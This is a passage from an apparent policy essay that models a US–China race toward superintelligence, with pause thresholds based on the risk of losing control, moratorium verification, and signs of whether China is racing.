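| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, neither has any reason to race.

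A large gap between the states makes a joint pause harder. A leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning would pause whatever the value of C, because it would probably win even if it were careful. But its rival would keep racing unless C was at least 3.9, since taking risks would be its best hope of catching up.

Anyone who thinks losing control could mean human extinction will put C far above these thresholds. Supporters of a race are more likely to dispute the 15 per cent risk estimate, which comes from surveys of AI researchers. If the risk is 5 per cent instead, the threshold for a mutual pause between equals rises from 1.6 to 2.9.

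A more serious objection is that a state that "pauses" in this model can still win, because it continues to develop ASI, more slowly and without risk. A real moratorium would leave both states without ASI. If each state valued that outcome halfway between winning and losing, and was sure to win if it raced alone, C would have to be at least 2.3 for the moratorium to hold. If a state considered a world without ASI no better than losing, C would have to be at least 5.7.

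Roussel and colleagues argue that governments now estimate C to be higher than they used to. They cite President Joe Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to share safety test results, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up. Later evidence is mixed. AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, and American voters turned against data centres two months later. But investors attributed much of the voters' opposition to local problems such as strained power and water supplies, so it is weak evidence of how people rate the danger of superintelligence.

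A government that wanted a moratorium might still not trust its rival to keep one. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has objected that an American halt would give China an enormous advantage. This is a good objection to stopping alone, but it applies to a joint moratorium only if China could cheat without being caught. The case for a joint moratorium therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors can still detect cheating as training gets cheaper.

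### Is China racing for the same goal?

Chinese companies are trying to build the same kind of AI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence that includes investing more than $53 billion over three years. Amazon would invest about twelve times as much over three years if it continued at its 2026 rate. Roussel and colleagues note that opponents of a moratorium cite Wu's plan as evidence that China would carry on alone.

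The Chinese government's published aims are more practical. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. It sets a target of more than 70 per cent of the country using AI devices and agents by 2027. A government with this aim needs good models and plenty of chips, but it does not have to be first.

China also lets companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of their best models, which anyone, including the US government, can then download. If Chinese leaders expected the next model to give its owner a decisive military advantage, they would probably keep its weights secret. But publishing makes sense for a follower, because it wins users and reduces what American companies can charge. The policy is therefore better evidence of what Chinese leaders think of today's models than of what they would do if one of their companies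 pulled ahead.

China could also have a secret programme alongside its companies' public work. Such a programme would need many advanced chips, which China lacks, and taking them from the leading companies would slow their public work. If those companies stopped publishing model weights, their best researchers disappeared from public life and the government began collecting their chips, these changes would be much stronger evidence of a race than a company's plan to build superintelligence. The same signs in the United States would alarm Chinese officials, so an American project meant to beat a Chinese one could lead China to start one.

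In the past, governments changed their budgets more in response to events the public could see than to intelligence of this sort. For AI, the most likely such event is probably a destructive cyberattack. But an attack would not necessarily increase the budget for building AI the way Sputnik increased the budget for space. If the attackers had used an American model, or one that anyone could download, officials might respond by restricting AI instead.

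A government would have the strongest reason to pay if investors withdrew while China kept advancing. American companies would then be cutting back just as officials became more worried, and chips and data centres would be cheaper to buy. The share falls of autumn 2026 make this easier to imagine, but it has not happened yet, and analysts still expect more than $1 trillion of private investment in 2027.
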